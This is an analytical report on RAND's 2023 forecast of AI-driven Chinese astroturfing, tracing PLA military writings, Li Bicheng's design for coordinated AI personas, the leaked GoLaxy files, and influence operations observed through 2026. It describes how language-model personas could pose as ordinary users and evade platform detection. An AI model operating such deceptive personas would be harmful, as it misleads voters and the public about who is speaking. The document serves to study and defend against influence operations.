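# RAND's 2023 "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" forecast of AI-driven Chinese astroturfing

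## What the 2023 RAND paper predicted

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support for a view by hiding who is behind it, often with many fake accounts. States use it in influence operations, which are organised, often covert efforts to change what a target public believes or discusses. Until recently, this took a lot of people. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its fake accounts from an office full of staff in St Petersburg, and China's pro-government commenters were nicknamed the "50 Cent Army" because they were supposedly paid half a yuan per post.

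*The Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation 3.0*, published in September 2023 by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, argued that AI was about to remove the need for most of the people who run astroturfing campaigns. William Marcellino, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Amanda Kerrigan, Lev Navarre Chao and Jackson Smith wrote it as a Perspective, RAND's format for short expert papers. They drafted it in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, and updated it lightly in May. RAND chose the topic and paid for the work from the independent research allowance in its contracts to run research centres for the US Defense Department.

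*Social Media Manipulation 3.0* relies on an earlier report for its general point that language models make influence operations cheaper and harder to spot. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) published that report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, in January through Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford. The RAND paper added a Chinese case, in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, targets Taiwan. RAND's five researchers chose China as an illustration and thought Russia, Iran and capable private groups could do the same things.

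### The messenger, not the message

Marcellino and colleagues open by describing an online friend who shares your hobby or your sports team. This friend posts about the big game and about dinner out with their spouse, gets American jokes, and may even write in Pittsburgh dialect. They share photographs of a camping trip and of the dog on the living room rug. They mention politics now and then, just often enough for you to know where they stand. In the scenario, this friend is one of hundreds, thousands or even millions of AI-generated personas, which are invented people with biographies, voices and habits, presented through fake accounts as part of a single attempt to sway public opinion. Many people already have online friends they haven't met in person. The paper cites estimates from the mid-2010s that the typical American had 15 to 20 of them.

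The sketch relies on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write and converse by predicting what comes next. Text-to-image models generate the pictures of the dog and the camping trip.

"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" sorts social media manipulation into three generations. Version 1.0 used ordinary programming. People wrote most of the posts, and scripts published them around the clock from accounts that could not hold a conversation, so the accounts were easy to spot. Version 2.0 added early machine learning. Accounts posted during normal human hours and could interact a little, and some spread deepfakes, such as the 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to tell his forces to surrender. Version 3.0 uses generative AI, which produces tailored text and images in bulk and may also determine when and where to post them. The paper had no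 documented network to cite for this generation, so the online friend serves as the example.

The line between 2.0 and 3.0 is a bit arbitrary. According to an endnote, the networks behind older deepfakes are technically generative AI as well. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" still classifies Beijing's reported uses of the technology up to that point, which were computer-generated profile pictures and synthetic spokespeople from a company in the United Kingdom, as 2.0.

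"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" argues that AI's main advance is in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message", and that better lies are only an incremental improvement. The likely reasoning is that a deepfake makes a single claim, which a journalist can debunk. A fake account that poses as a fellow sports fan and doubts that Taiwan is worth defending is only giving an opinion, so all anyone can check is who is behind the account. When a few thousand such accounts express the same doubt, it starts to look like common sense.

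Even in early 2023, imitating how a particular group writes took very little effort. When asked for five tweets from NASCAR fans in Southern American English, ChatGPT produced text that the authors thought nobody scrolling past would recognize as fake. Including five sample posts in the prompt improved the output a great deal. For a full-scale network, "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" expected an operator to fine-tune a model, training it further on examples of the people it should imitate. This would require perhaps 100 labelled texts per type of person, or five to ten pictures for an image model.

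### Four gains, and what they cost

"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" lists four improvements over earlier generations. The first is authenticity. According to the paper, AI accounts can pass as human in short exchanges but may give themselves away over longer ones. This fits poorly with its opening sketch, in which the friend is a long acquaintance. ChatGPT then kept track of about 3,000 words of a conversation, so a persona that relied on it alone would soon have forgotten the camping trip.

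If a model can write convincingly by itself, it can also replace human labour. In version 2.0, an operator had to choose between convincing accounts, which needed many staff, and cheap ones. A model would remove that trade-off. Its posts would also be harder to detect, because platforms had often caught botnets by their repetition, and a model can phrase the same opinion in many ways. Software for recognising AI text did not solve this problem in 2023. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" notes that asking ChatGPT to vary its words could fool OpenAI's own detector.

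"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" overstates its case on cost when it claims that, after the up-front expense, costs "do not increase as you scale". AI can make each post cheaper, but total costs still rise with the number of posts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a human-written post costs 40 cents in wages, while an AI system costs $2,000 to set up and then one cent per post. The AI pays for itself after about 5,100 posts, since each one saves 39 cents. If a person checks every AI post, working six times as fast as a writer and finding three in four usable, the running cost rises to about ten cents per published post.

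| Posts | Human writers | AI, unchecked | AI, with a human checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $400 | $2,010 | about $2,100 |
| 100,000 | $40,000 | $3,000 | about $12,200 |
| 1 million | $400,000 | $12,000 | about $104,000 |
| 10 million | $4 million | $102,000 | about $1.02 million |

"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" correctly predicted that AI would make each astroturfed post cost far less. Total spending still grows, however, and most of it still goes to wages if people check the output.

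These figures are not far from real ones. A month before the RAND paper appeared, Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put a human-written post at about 44 cents and an AI post at about one cent, working from job adverts and press reports about Russian troll farms (the human figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 6 cents to $1.91). Musser thought that most operators would keep a human checker, at least with the models of 2023. Under that arrangement AI becomes cheaper than writing by hand roughly when

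speed-up from checking instead of writing > 1 ÷ share of outputs that are usable.

If a person can check posts four times as fast as they can write them, using a language model breaks even when one output in four is usable, which is also the average threshold in Musser's simulations. With three in four usable, a campaign of ten million tweets would save about $3 million, or roughly two thirds of the writing cost. Musser thought full automation made sense mainly for campaigns meant to distract, where the quality of individual posts doesn't matter.

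Musser says that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing their posts. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), text-message verification for one fake account cost an average of 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan over the year to July 2025. If each account in the invented example makes 100 posts before the platform removes it, ten million posts require 100,000 accounts. Verifying them would cost $26,000 at the American price or $493,000 at the Japanese price, which is nearly five times the cost of writing all the posts with the unchecked AI.

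Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, who co-wrote the RAND paper, softened the claim a month later. In TIME's *The U.S. Isn’t Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023), they called the cost "relatively fixed", which is closer to the truth. They also cited a developer who had built a self-running disinformation account from off-the-shelf tools for $400.

### When writing is cheap, delivery is the bottleneck

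Marcellino and colleagues divide an operation into content generation (making the posts) and content delivery (getting them in front of people through accounts). Russian actors had used botnets for delivery since at least 2012 and Chinese actors since at least 2014, but they lacked enough good material to post. AI supplies that material, and it might also help with delivery if LLMs take over scheduling the posts.

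"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" seems to give two views of how hard delivery is. Its threat analysis says that acquiring fake accounts has never been a great hurdle, but its discussion of countermeasures suggests that accounts may become "the new limiting factor". The two statements can both be true, since accounts may not have been a great obstacle while writing was the bottleneck, but could become the limit once writing costs next to nothing. If accounts and audiences do become the limit, a thousandfold drop in the price of text won't bring anything like a thousandfold rise in influence.

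"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" also speculated about how AI would change the use of particular tactics, which it took from a Harvard catalogue of media manipulation. It predicted that astroturfing with bots would "increase dramatically". Gaming search engines and hashtags would probably grow too, though it might still need human expertise. Paid promotion might shrink, and so might the use of cheapfakes, which are crude edits and old pictures with new captions. The paper made no firm prediction about memes and misleading infographics, because a model can produce them quickly but a good one may need human insight.

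The paper's guess about paid promotion looks weak because a language model can supply the text an operator would get from a paid influencer, but not the audience.

### Taiwan

"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" calls Taiwan the focal point of China's social media manipulation abroad. In 2018, Taiwan's government first accused the PLA of using fake accounts to interfere in an election. Much of the material then came from state media. By the 2020 election, the methods also included websites that mass-produced false stories, offers to buy popular Taiwanese accounts, and payments to influencers. Foreign researchers judged the effect on the result minimal at best, though they saw political polarisation worsen somewhat.

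One reason was that the posts were easy to spot. Some of them used simplified characters, the script of the mainland, where Taiwanese people write traditional ones. For each familiar tactic the authors set out what had gone wrong before and what AI might change:

| Tactic | Past failing | Expected change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Astroturfing with bots | People wrote the comments, which limited quality and scale | Dramatic increase, in voices nearly indistinguishable from human ones |
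| Paid influencers | Blatant one-off plugs for Beijing stood out | May shrink, as Beijing generates its own viral posts |
| Cheapfakes | Easy to identify, and slow enough for Taipei to debunk | May give way to realistic fakes, in numbers that could swamp the response |
| Impersonation | Beijing had to pressure real people into false statements | Text in anyone's style and fake pictures of them, with no coercion |
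| Keyword squatting (flooding the search results for a term) | Campaigns about Xinjiang lacked variety | Same mechanism, with the writing automated |
| Swarming (spamming a discussion) | Commenters were inconsistent at avoiding detection and at pushing a set story | An endless supply of unique comments |
| Testimonials | Looked scripted and ran on state media | Personal stories in bulk, from every kind of person |

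Fixing the script mistake doesn't require AI, since ordinary software converts simplified characters to traditional ones. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" also describes a deeper problem. It argues that translation tools could already handle plain language, but that China's internet censorship keeps its own propagandists from learning how people elsewhere joke and argue. The Washington Times (2023) reported this point. A model trained on the open internet has learned much of this, and the paper suggests that fine-tuning on Taiwanese social media could "revolutionize" the content.

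"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" also acknowledges that it could not determine how far a labour shortage had held Beijing back. This affects the whole cost argument, because if a shortage had not been a constraint, cheaper labour would change less than the table implies. Musser raises a related doubt, that an office that gains standing from the size of its staff may not want to replace them.

### The forecast in testable form

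Scattered through the paper are claims that later events can bear on:

- By 2024, generative AI could make it possible to target the whole United States with tailored content. In 2016 Russia had gone after key demographics and swing states.
- Operators would chain AI models together into end-to-end systems that write, schedule, post and coordinate by themselves.
- The threats would emerge "in months rather than years".
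- Against Taiwan, AI astroturfing would increase dramatically, while paid influencers and crude fakes might fade.
- China could extend its efforts to countries it had mostly left alone, such as Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and parts of Europe.

In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) distinguishes "tailored" from "targeted". Social media already let an operator choose who sees a message. Generative AI would let the operator write a different message for each group, or even each person.

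Some of these claims are hard to disprove. The one about 2024 concerns a "potential", so an election without any such campaign would not refute it. End-to-end systems and arrival within months are part of a scenario for which readers "should prepare", not a firm prediction. The Taiwan projections are firmer and include a sign to look for, a Chinese language model built on Taiwanese text, for instance from PTT, a forum the paper compares to Reddit. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan (2024) returned to the subject in a RAND video, *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare*, released on 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. Its description still used the phrase "could revolutionize" for AI's effect on manipulation.

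### What the authors doubted

Marcellino and colleagues say they had no evidence that Beijing was using generative AI to produce and publish social media posts. They base their case for Chinese interest on the writings of military researchers, including Li Bicheng, who had sketched a network of AI personas in 2019. No one had definitively proved that the Chinese government was responsible for the pro-China accounts already known, although researchers, platforms and governments broadly agreed that it was.

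"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" also expressed doubts about the technology. Chatbots wrote text that an attentive reader would find off, and image models drew hands with seven fingers. GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to develop, and running ChatGPT might cost $100,000 a day. The paper said these costs could deter private groups but hardly a military with a budget above $290 billion. It also noted that models could take in only a few pages at a time, so an LLM could not follow the whole of *The Lord of the Rings* as a person can.

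Most of this has dated quickly. Models on sale since 2024 accept a million tokens (the word fragments they read and write), enough for the whole novel, so a model can now keep track of a persona's camping trip. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a broad knowledge test also fell, from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 18 cents in February 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. At Musser's estimate of 40 tokens for a short post, the price of generating a million posts fell from about $1,500 to about $7, excluding the cost of the input.

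*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year, even as the newest top models become more expensive to run. The price of a fixed level probably matters more for propaganda. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that even the original ChatGPT would be more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs. The claim that costs do not grow with scale has therefore become nearly true of writing the posts, but no truer of the accounts needed to publish them.

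"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" raises a last doubt that cheaper models do not resolve, which is whether manipulation campaigns change minds. It cites research in which campaigns failed to shift strongly held opinions, and a study of covert pro-Western accounts that had very little influence. It also cites some evidence of effects, though their size and duration are uncertain, and notes that America's adversaries evidently believe the method works. The paper says "we do not have clarity on how serious the threat is."

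## What Chinese military writings and company files show

Marcellino and colleagues had no evidence that Beijing was running AI personas, so they based their case about China on what its military researchers had published. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun had already argued for this method in *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (2021). They thought other researchers spent too much time on the "outputs" of Chinese disinformation (the posts and their effects) and too little on the "inputs" (the thinking and preparation behind them). Articles have an advantage over posts because their authors usually sign them, but military researchers also write about many things their armies never do.

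In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that offers a system close to the one described in the RAND paper.

### Why an army works on public opinion

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese state, so its first duty is to keep the Party in power. Marcellino and colleagues give this duty as the main reason for the PLA's interest in foreign social media. During the Arab Spring of the early 2010s, protesters organised on American platforms and brought down authoritarian governments, and Chinese leaders worried that the same could happen to them.

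Chinese writers now worry about AI in much the same way. In 2023 the Party-run newspaper China Daily warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that PLA researchers widely believed the United States was building such tools or already using them against China. Chinese writers therefore tend to present their own influence operations as self-defence.

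The PLA has had a doctrine for this work since the mid-2000s, the "Three Warfares" of public opinion, psychological and legal warfare. Since the late 2010s, its researchers have increasingly written about "cognitive domain operations", which Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes as an update for the age of AI. The researchers divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains, the last of which covers what people believe and decide. An army that can get a country's leaders to give up has less to destroy. Not everyone in the PLA accepts this scheme. A 2020 textbook from its National Defense University lists space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology among the new domains of war, but not cognition.

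### From "synthetic information" to chatbots

Since at least 2005, PLA researchers have wanted to make "synthetic information", meaning fake content that contains some real material. They suggested videos in which enemy leaders appear to give their troops false orders, and sensational political news about those leaders, neither of which requires a believable persona.

Base 311, the only PLA unit dedicated to the Three Warfares, shows a clearer interest in blending in. It mainly targets Taiwan, and some of its staff publish under the name of a front company, Huayi Broadcasting. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun followed their articles over several years. In 2011 an editor there recommended microblogs as a new channel for propaganda. By 2014 the staff wanted propagandists to learn the vocabulary of young Taiwanese, though mainly to support radio broadcasts. In May 2016, after the Democratic Progressive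 Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won Taiwan's presidency, the staff called for more "online public opinion intervention".

An October 2018 article by Base 311 researchers and military engineers covered the equipment for cognitive domain operations. It recommended faster research into posting on social platforms in real time, imitating voices with deep learning and tracking public sentiment, and it listed Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE as platforms to study. A month later, Taiwan held local elections in which its government accused the PLA of interfering. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun conclude that Base 311 prepared for such a campaign and "may have executed" it.

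The other article was about Facebook, and Marcellino and colleagues think it was meant as a how-to guide. In general terms, it advised operators to become ordinary members of existing communities and bring in politics only later. This is the closest the Chinese writings come to the online friend in RAND's opening scenario. Marcellino and colleagues call it exactly the tactic that generative AI would be good at. That was doubtful in 2023, given their own worry about how well AI accounts would perform in long exchanges.

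In a 2022 article, two PLA researchers urged China to use social bots for a cruder tactic called "information bombing", which means flooding an opponent's social networks to drown out criticism. This requires volume much more than plausible messengers.

PLA researchers seem to have started paying attention to ChatGPT in March 2023, about four months after its release. Several then wrote about it in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper. Hu Xiaofeng, a prominent PLA researcher, expected people to use it to produce fake news and imitate other people's writing. Another contributor thought language models would be more useful than deepfakes for social bots, because a model can learn someone's style and converse as that person. One article, however, described full military use as "relatively far away", since the armed forces had little suitable training data and soldiers might not trust a system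 whose reasoning they couldn't inspect. Another warned that ChatGPT's American makers had given it a bias that would nudge Chinese users towards Western values.

The closest match to RAND's argument appeared in an April 2023 article co-written by a researcher at an institute that supplies the PLA's command systems. According to the article, bots with personalities and political leanings could hold long conversations and would be more influential and harder to notice than human astroturfers.

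It is often hard to tell whether such passages are proposals. "ChatGPT could produce fake news" may be a plan, a forecast or a warning about the Americans, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledges that much of what he surveyed concerns the American threat. He argues that this shouldn't clear the PLA of suspicion, because its researchers usually write that way and it already runs influence operations. That seems fair, but it also makes the number of articles on the subject weak evidence of intent. Explicit recommendations are stronger evidence, but there are few of them. Beauchamp-Mustafaga mentions at least two articles that openly call on the PLA to adopt social bots.

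### Li Bicheng's design

Marcellino and colleagues' main example of Chinese intent is Li Bicheng, who has worked since at least 2016 on a system for what he calls "online public opinion struggle". Li spent his earlier career in PLA research institutes. He is now a professor at Huaqiao University, a civilian institution, and no longer claims a military affiliation.

The meaning of this post is open to dispute. Li has held grants from China's National Social Science Fund, which would be normal for a civilian academic. But he still publishes with PLA researchers and, according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, still receives PLA money. RAND's researchers conclude that he probably keeps his military ties, which seems right. Yang (2024), in *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*, went further and described him as believed to be partly responsible for managing China's campaigns.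 The 2023 paper and the testimony show that he designs systems and publishes the designs, but they contain no evidence that he helps manage campaigns.

In June 2019 Li and two co-authors, one of them from Base 311, complained that bots wrote mechanically. The posts took no account of personality, occupation or age, so platforms found and deleted them easily. Their remedy was a system with five capabilities:

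1. Receive reports on the state of public opinion, and orders, from a command centre.
2. Choose a text-generation model to fit the topic, style and tone in the orders, and write posts with particular character traits.
3. Adjust the timing and method to current opinion online.
4. Publish the posts in line with each account's set habits.
5. Coordinate several AI agents so that they work on the same aim.

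In an invented example, a system ordered to make voters doubt an arms purchase might write a worried post in the voice of a retired teacher. It might publish the post once the purchase is in the news, at an hour when the teacher is usually online, and then have a young engineer's account agree.

Marcellino and colleagues thought LLMs would clearly help write the posts, the part Li had complained about. They thought LLMs might also handle timing, publishing and coordination, because newer models could plan a task, try it and revise the plan. They did not give LLMs a role in receiving orders.

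Li was slower to move to the new models. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he published work that used a version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to make generated text more emotional. Marcellino and colleagues classify that research as social media manipulation 2.0.

RAND gave Li a 183-page study the following year. Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, in *Dr. Li Bicheng, or How China Learned to Stop Worrying* (2024), describe a wider research programme around the 2019 design. The Washington Times (2024) lists the six steps of an operation as Li sees them:

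- find key information
- choose the media to carry it
- write content for each platform
- pick the timing and method of delivery
- amplify the message until it becomes a "hot spot"
- keep shaping the discussion afterwards

Chinese researchers were also building a simulated social network, which Yang calls a "supernetwork", to test whether generated posts move opinion in the intended direction before anyone publishes them.

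The study's technical evaluation of Li's research concluded that the LLMs of 2024 were good enough to run his proposed system, and that China probably had the capacity to put it into operation. This is believable for writing posts, since a passable short post demands little of an LLM. It is less believable for running accounts. In a passage that The Washington Times quotes, Li says social bots must first defeat the checks that platforms run on accounts, and a better language model doesn't do that by itself. He also wrote in 2023 that automated posting was still inefficient and needed human labour, and his design keeps people in an overseeing role, much like the human checkers Musser expected.

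The Washington Times also reported that the PLA had "already been detected" using ChatGPT through Spamouflage, a long-running propaganda network. This is probably a mistake, since Meta has linked Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement. Eight months earlier, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a co-author of the study, had testified to a congressional advisory commission that there was no direct evidence of the PLA using generative AI for influence operations.

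### The GoLaxy files

The GoLaxy files are useful partly because they don't come from RAND, whose 2023 paper, 2024 testimony and book-length study share authors and many sources. In April 2025 a colleague sent a link to 399 pages of documents, nearly all in Chinese, to Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist now at Vanderbilt. (He is not the Goldstein of the 2023 report on language models.) He examined them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin. The New York Times reported on the documents on 5 August, and Vanderbilt later released the archive as *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson.

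The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, set up GoLaxy in 2010. The company publicly offers data collection and analysis of public sentiment. According to the Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy says in the files that it can also reshape public opinion for the Chinese government with a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

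GoLaxy denied the findings and told the Times that it mainly used open data and did not single out US officials. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* says that pages on GoLaxy's website, including a section on government relationships, began to disappear after the Times asked for comment. The deletions make it less likely that the documents were forged, but they don't show that the product works.

GoLaxy is part of a larger industry. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how the Party came to rely on private firms for censorship, surveillance and propaganda because its own offices could not manage online opinion at the scale needed. Procurement records from outside the leak provide some evidence of who GoLaxy's customers are. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists the Party's internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai, along with a buyer recorded only as "A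 Unit", a label that military and intelligence bodies often use to hide their names.

The best-known claim from the files is that GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 sitting members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. The Record says that the 117 were all Republicans. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* instead describes a dashboard covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. The number 117 is unlikely to appear in both accounts by chance, so one of them may have misread it. Either way, a profile of a politician isn't evidence of a campaign against them, since lobbyists also keep files on members of Congress.

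The Taiwan material is more detailed. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, published its analysis in March 2026. The Online Citizen's account lists 170 files on politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. The database also covers 75 parties and nearly 24,000 civic associations, and each party's entry has a field for its attitude to China. One report tracked 634,448 items of online content in the weeks before the January 2024 election. According to Taipei Times (2026), the purpose is to monitor opinion during elections and prepare tailored campaigns to divide Taiwanese society.

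Another project in the files was to create at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English across ten scripted scenarios. These closely resemble the personas that the RAND paper forecast, but the number is near the bottom of its range of "hundreds, thousands or even millions".

### How closely the two designs match

GoPro has four parts, which monitor politics, identify targets, generate content and distribute it. Set beside Li's five, they look like this:

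| Li's design | Nearest part of GoPro | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Receive opinion reports and orders | Daily monitoring of events, trends and the stance of major accounts | Close on the reports; the orders would presumably come from the customer |
| Write posts with character traits | AI drafting and rewriting in several styles for particular audiences | Very close |
| Adjust timing and method | Trend tracking, which could inform timing | Partial |
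| Publish according to set habits | Automatic posts, comments and reposts from hundreds of humanlike accounts | Close |
| Coordinate several AI agents | One central dashboard for all the accounts | Same aim, with more central control |
| No separate part | Identification of influential people | GoLaxy's addition |

GoLaxy says it filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders around the time of the territory's 2020 national security law. This work predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about what generative AI adds.

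The resemblance doesn't show that GoLaxy copied Li, because anyone automating astroturfing would need to watch the discussion, write posts and publish them. Base 311 is a possible connection, since Li wrote with one of its researchers and the files list the unit as a GoLaxy client. But GoLaxy also sells monitoring, and being listed as a client doesn't show which product the unit bought.

Like Li, GoLaxy treats accounts as a difficulty. Its files describe a remaining bottleneck in building convincing fake accounts in bulk without alerting the platforms, and they set out procedures for avoiding detection. This supports the RAND paper's suggestion that accounts could become the limiting factor once AI does the writing.

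### What the documents can prove

Recorded Future (2025), a security company that studied PLA interest in generative AI for intelligence work, warns that articles by PLA personnel do not necessarily represent official policy and that firms selling AI tools have a reason to exaggerate what the tools do. Both warnings apply here as well. GoLaxy seems to have written its GoPro pitch for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an audience it would have wanted to impress.

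The files are reasonable evidence of what data GoLaxy collected, including 23 million household records, but weaker evidence that its personas worked as described or persuaded anyone. Doublethink Lab looked for accounts in use and identified four that it confidently attributes to GoLaxy, partly because company engineers followed or befriended two of them. This suggests that GoLaxy ran some accounts itself, but four accounts do not show that it ran personas on a large scale. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Defense One that it "remains unclear" whether AI increases the impact of influence operations.

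Beauchamp-Mustafaga noted in 2024 that researchers in the Strategic Support Force, the branch that then included Base 311, had published relatively little about generative AI. He offered several explanations, including slow adoption, a decision that the technology wasn't worth pursuing, and the limits of public sources. GoLaxy's client list makes a lack of interest less likely, but it doesn't show whether the PLA has used AI personas.

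### Would the Party allow it?

Marcellino and colleagues leave open whether the Party would let an AI system depart from its line, even in posts meant only for foreigners. Chinese propaganda abroad often keeps to messages acceptable at home, and its covert campaigns have mostly done the same. This matters for astroturfing because a convincing Taiwanese persona would sometimes have to call Taiwan a country and complain about Beijing. An official who approved such posts could get into trouble.

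Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought PLA units might avoid generative AI for this reason, or spend time training politically reliable models that would probably perform worse. PLA-linked experts had already seen the problem when they asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from and it answered "China".

The GoLaxy files suggest a partial way around this. Much of the Taiwan material concerns quarrels among the Taiwanese, and a persona that attacks one local party on behalf of another hardly needs to mention Beijing. This could help divide Taiwanese voters, but it would do less to win them over to unification, because a persona arguing for unification has to say something about the Chinese Communist Party.

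## Chinese operations observed since 2023

Taiwan elected a president in January 2024, four months after RAND published *Social Media Manipulation 3.0*. Around the time of the vote, videos circulated that used AI-generated newsreaders to attack politicians from the governing Democratic Progressive Party. Microsoft traced them to Spamouflage, the police-linked propaganda network. The videos drew almost no reaction from real users, and the party's candidate, Lai Ching-te, won.

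The computer-generated newsreaders fit the paper's timetable of "months rather than years", but Marcellino and colleagues had warned about astroturfing, and they had put Beijing's earlier synthetic spokespeople in version 2.0. A computer-generated newsreader may make a message look more professional, but viewers are unlikely to mistake it for an ordinary social media user, such as a fellow sports fan.

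AI made a similarly modest difference in the American election that November. In September 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, called AI an accelerant of foreign influence but "not yet a revolutionary influence tool". According to GZERO Media's *How US adversaries are messing with the election*, officials thought Russia was the most active of the countries using AI. A later assessment in the AI Incident Database found that AI had helped Russia, Iran and China put out more content, often of low quality, without making it more persuasive.

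More direct evidence about Taiwan comes from a Chinese content farm, a website that mass-produces articles. *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post there that still contained a line of an AI prompt, which asked for a rewrite in traditional characters, for Taiwanese readers, of no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the post's editing history. Content farms therefore do seem to be using AI to write for Taiwanese readers in the correct script. But a content-farm article doesn't need a believable persona, so the post is evidence only about content generation.

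The same article describes a Chinese network that targeted Taiwan and that Meta reported removing in March 2026. Its accounts used Taiwanese internet addresses, and people seem to have coordinated them by hand. The network spent about $15,000 on advertisements. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" had suggested that paid promotion might decline.

RAND's prediction that China would target countries it had mostly left alone has held up better, at least for Japan. The Record's *Meta says it disrupted influence operations linked to China, Iran, Romania* describes a network that targeted Japan, Myanmar and Taiwan and used some profile photos that were probably AI-generated. Meta removed the network before it built much of an audience.

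### Three hundred operators in one province

The best evidence on labour is a status report described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). It came from a ChatGPT user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish the status report, which was clearly about the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

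The user also shared other reports on what they called "cyber special operations". According to one, 300 operators worked in a single province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The reports described using AI to monitor, profile targets, translate and write. Much of it ran locally on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run beyond their makers' control. The province's teams had reportedly experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm these experiments or the staff numbers, but it found rare hashtags from the reports on real accounts, which makes the reports' other claims more believable.

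A team of 300 is hard to reconcile with the forecast that AI would remove the need for most of the people, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because nobody knows how many people the province employed before or how many it would need today without AI. The reports help explain why a language model might not shrink such a team very much, since the staff did far more than write posts. They filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, and by the user's account some posed as US immigration officials to frighten a critic in America. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of another critic's relatives, a task for which a language model could only draft the text.

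The operations drew little engagement for the amount of work involved. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. In the Takaichi campaign, the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each. By the user's own count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the surviving posts may understate its reach.

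These operators also differ from RAND's example, the PLA. Most of the Chinese operations that companies have caught using AI appear to be run by the police or by contractors for provincial governments. This affects what AI is useful for, because an army unit trying to make Taiwanese voters doubt their government needs personas those voters will trust, while a police unit trying to silence an exile online can use false complaints and abuse that need not sound very authentic.

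This evidence does not rule out PLA involvement. The police-linked user carelessly described secret operations to OpenAI, an American company, but OpenAI would have no record of a military unit's work with a local model.

### Fake Americans and old accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes the closest match to the online friend in RAND's forecast. OpenAI had banned a group of users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and cartoons in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments in this campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity bills.

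The users had ChatGPT edit an internal report on how to run Facebook accounts. It called for "real, trustworthy and daily life personas" that would begin with lifestyle posts and commentary, interact with one another, and have backup accounts ready. The users also asked for code to automate logins. This approach is fairly close to what Marcellino and colleagues had described, and to the advice on joining communities that PLA researchers published in 2018. The activity OpenAI found on X was cruder. Fake accounts posted the cartoons next to links to real news stories and attracted little authentic engagement.

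The campaign does illustrate the paper's point about messengers. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) points out that electricity prices near data centres really have risen, by up to 267% in some areas according to Bloomberg. A fact-checker would have little to correct in the comments, because the deception lay in who was making them. It also left the operators with little to achieve, since many Americans already disliked data centres. (OpenAI has an interest here too, as it depends on those data centres.)

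In August 2026 X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, only about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. Those 200 were probably part of the campaign described in OpenAI's report, since at least two of X's sample images had already appeared there. The bot farm's size fits the forecast of mass astroturfing, but X did not say what the other accounts were doing.

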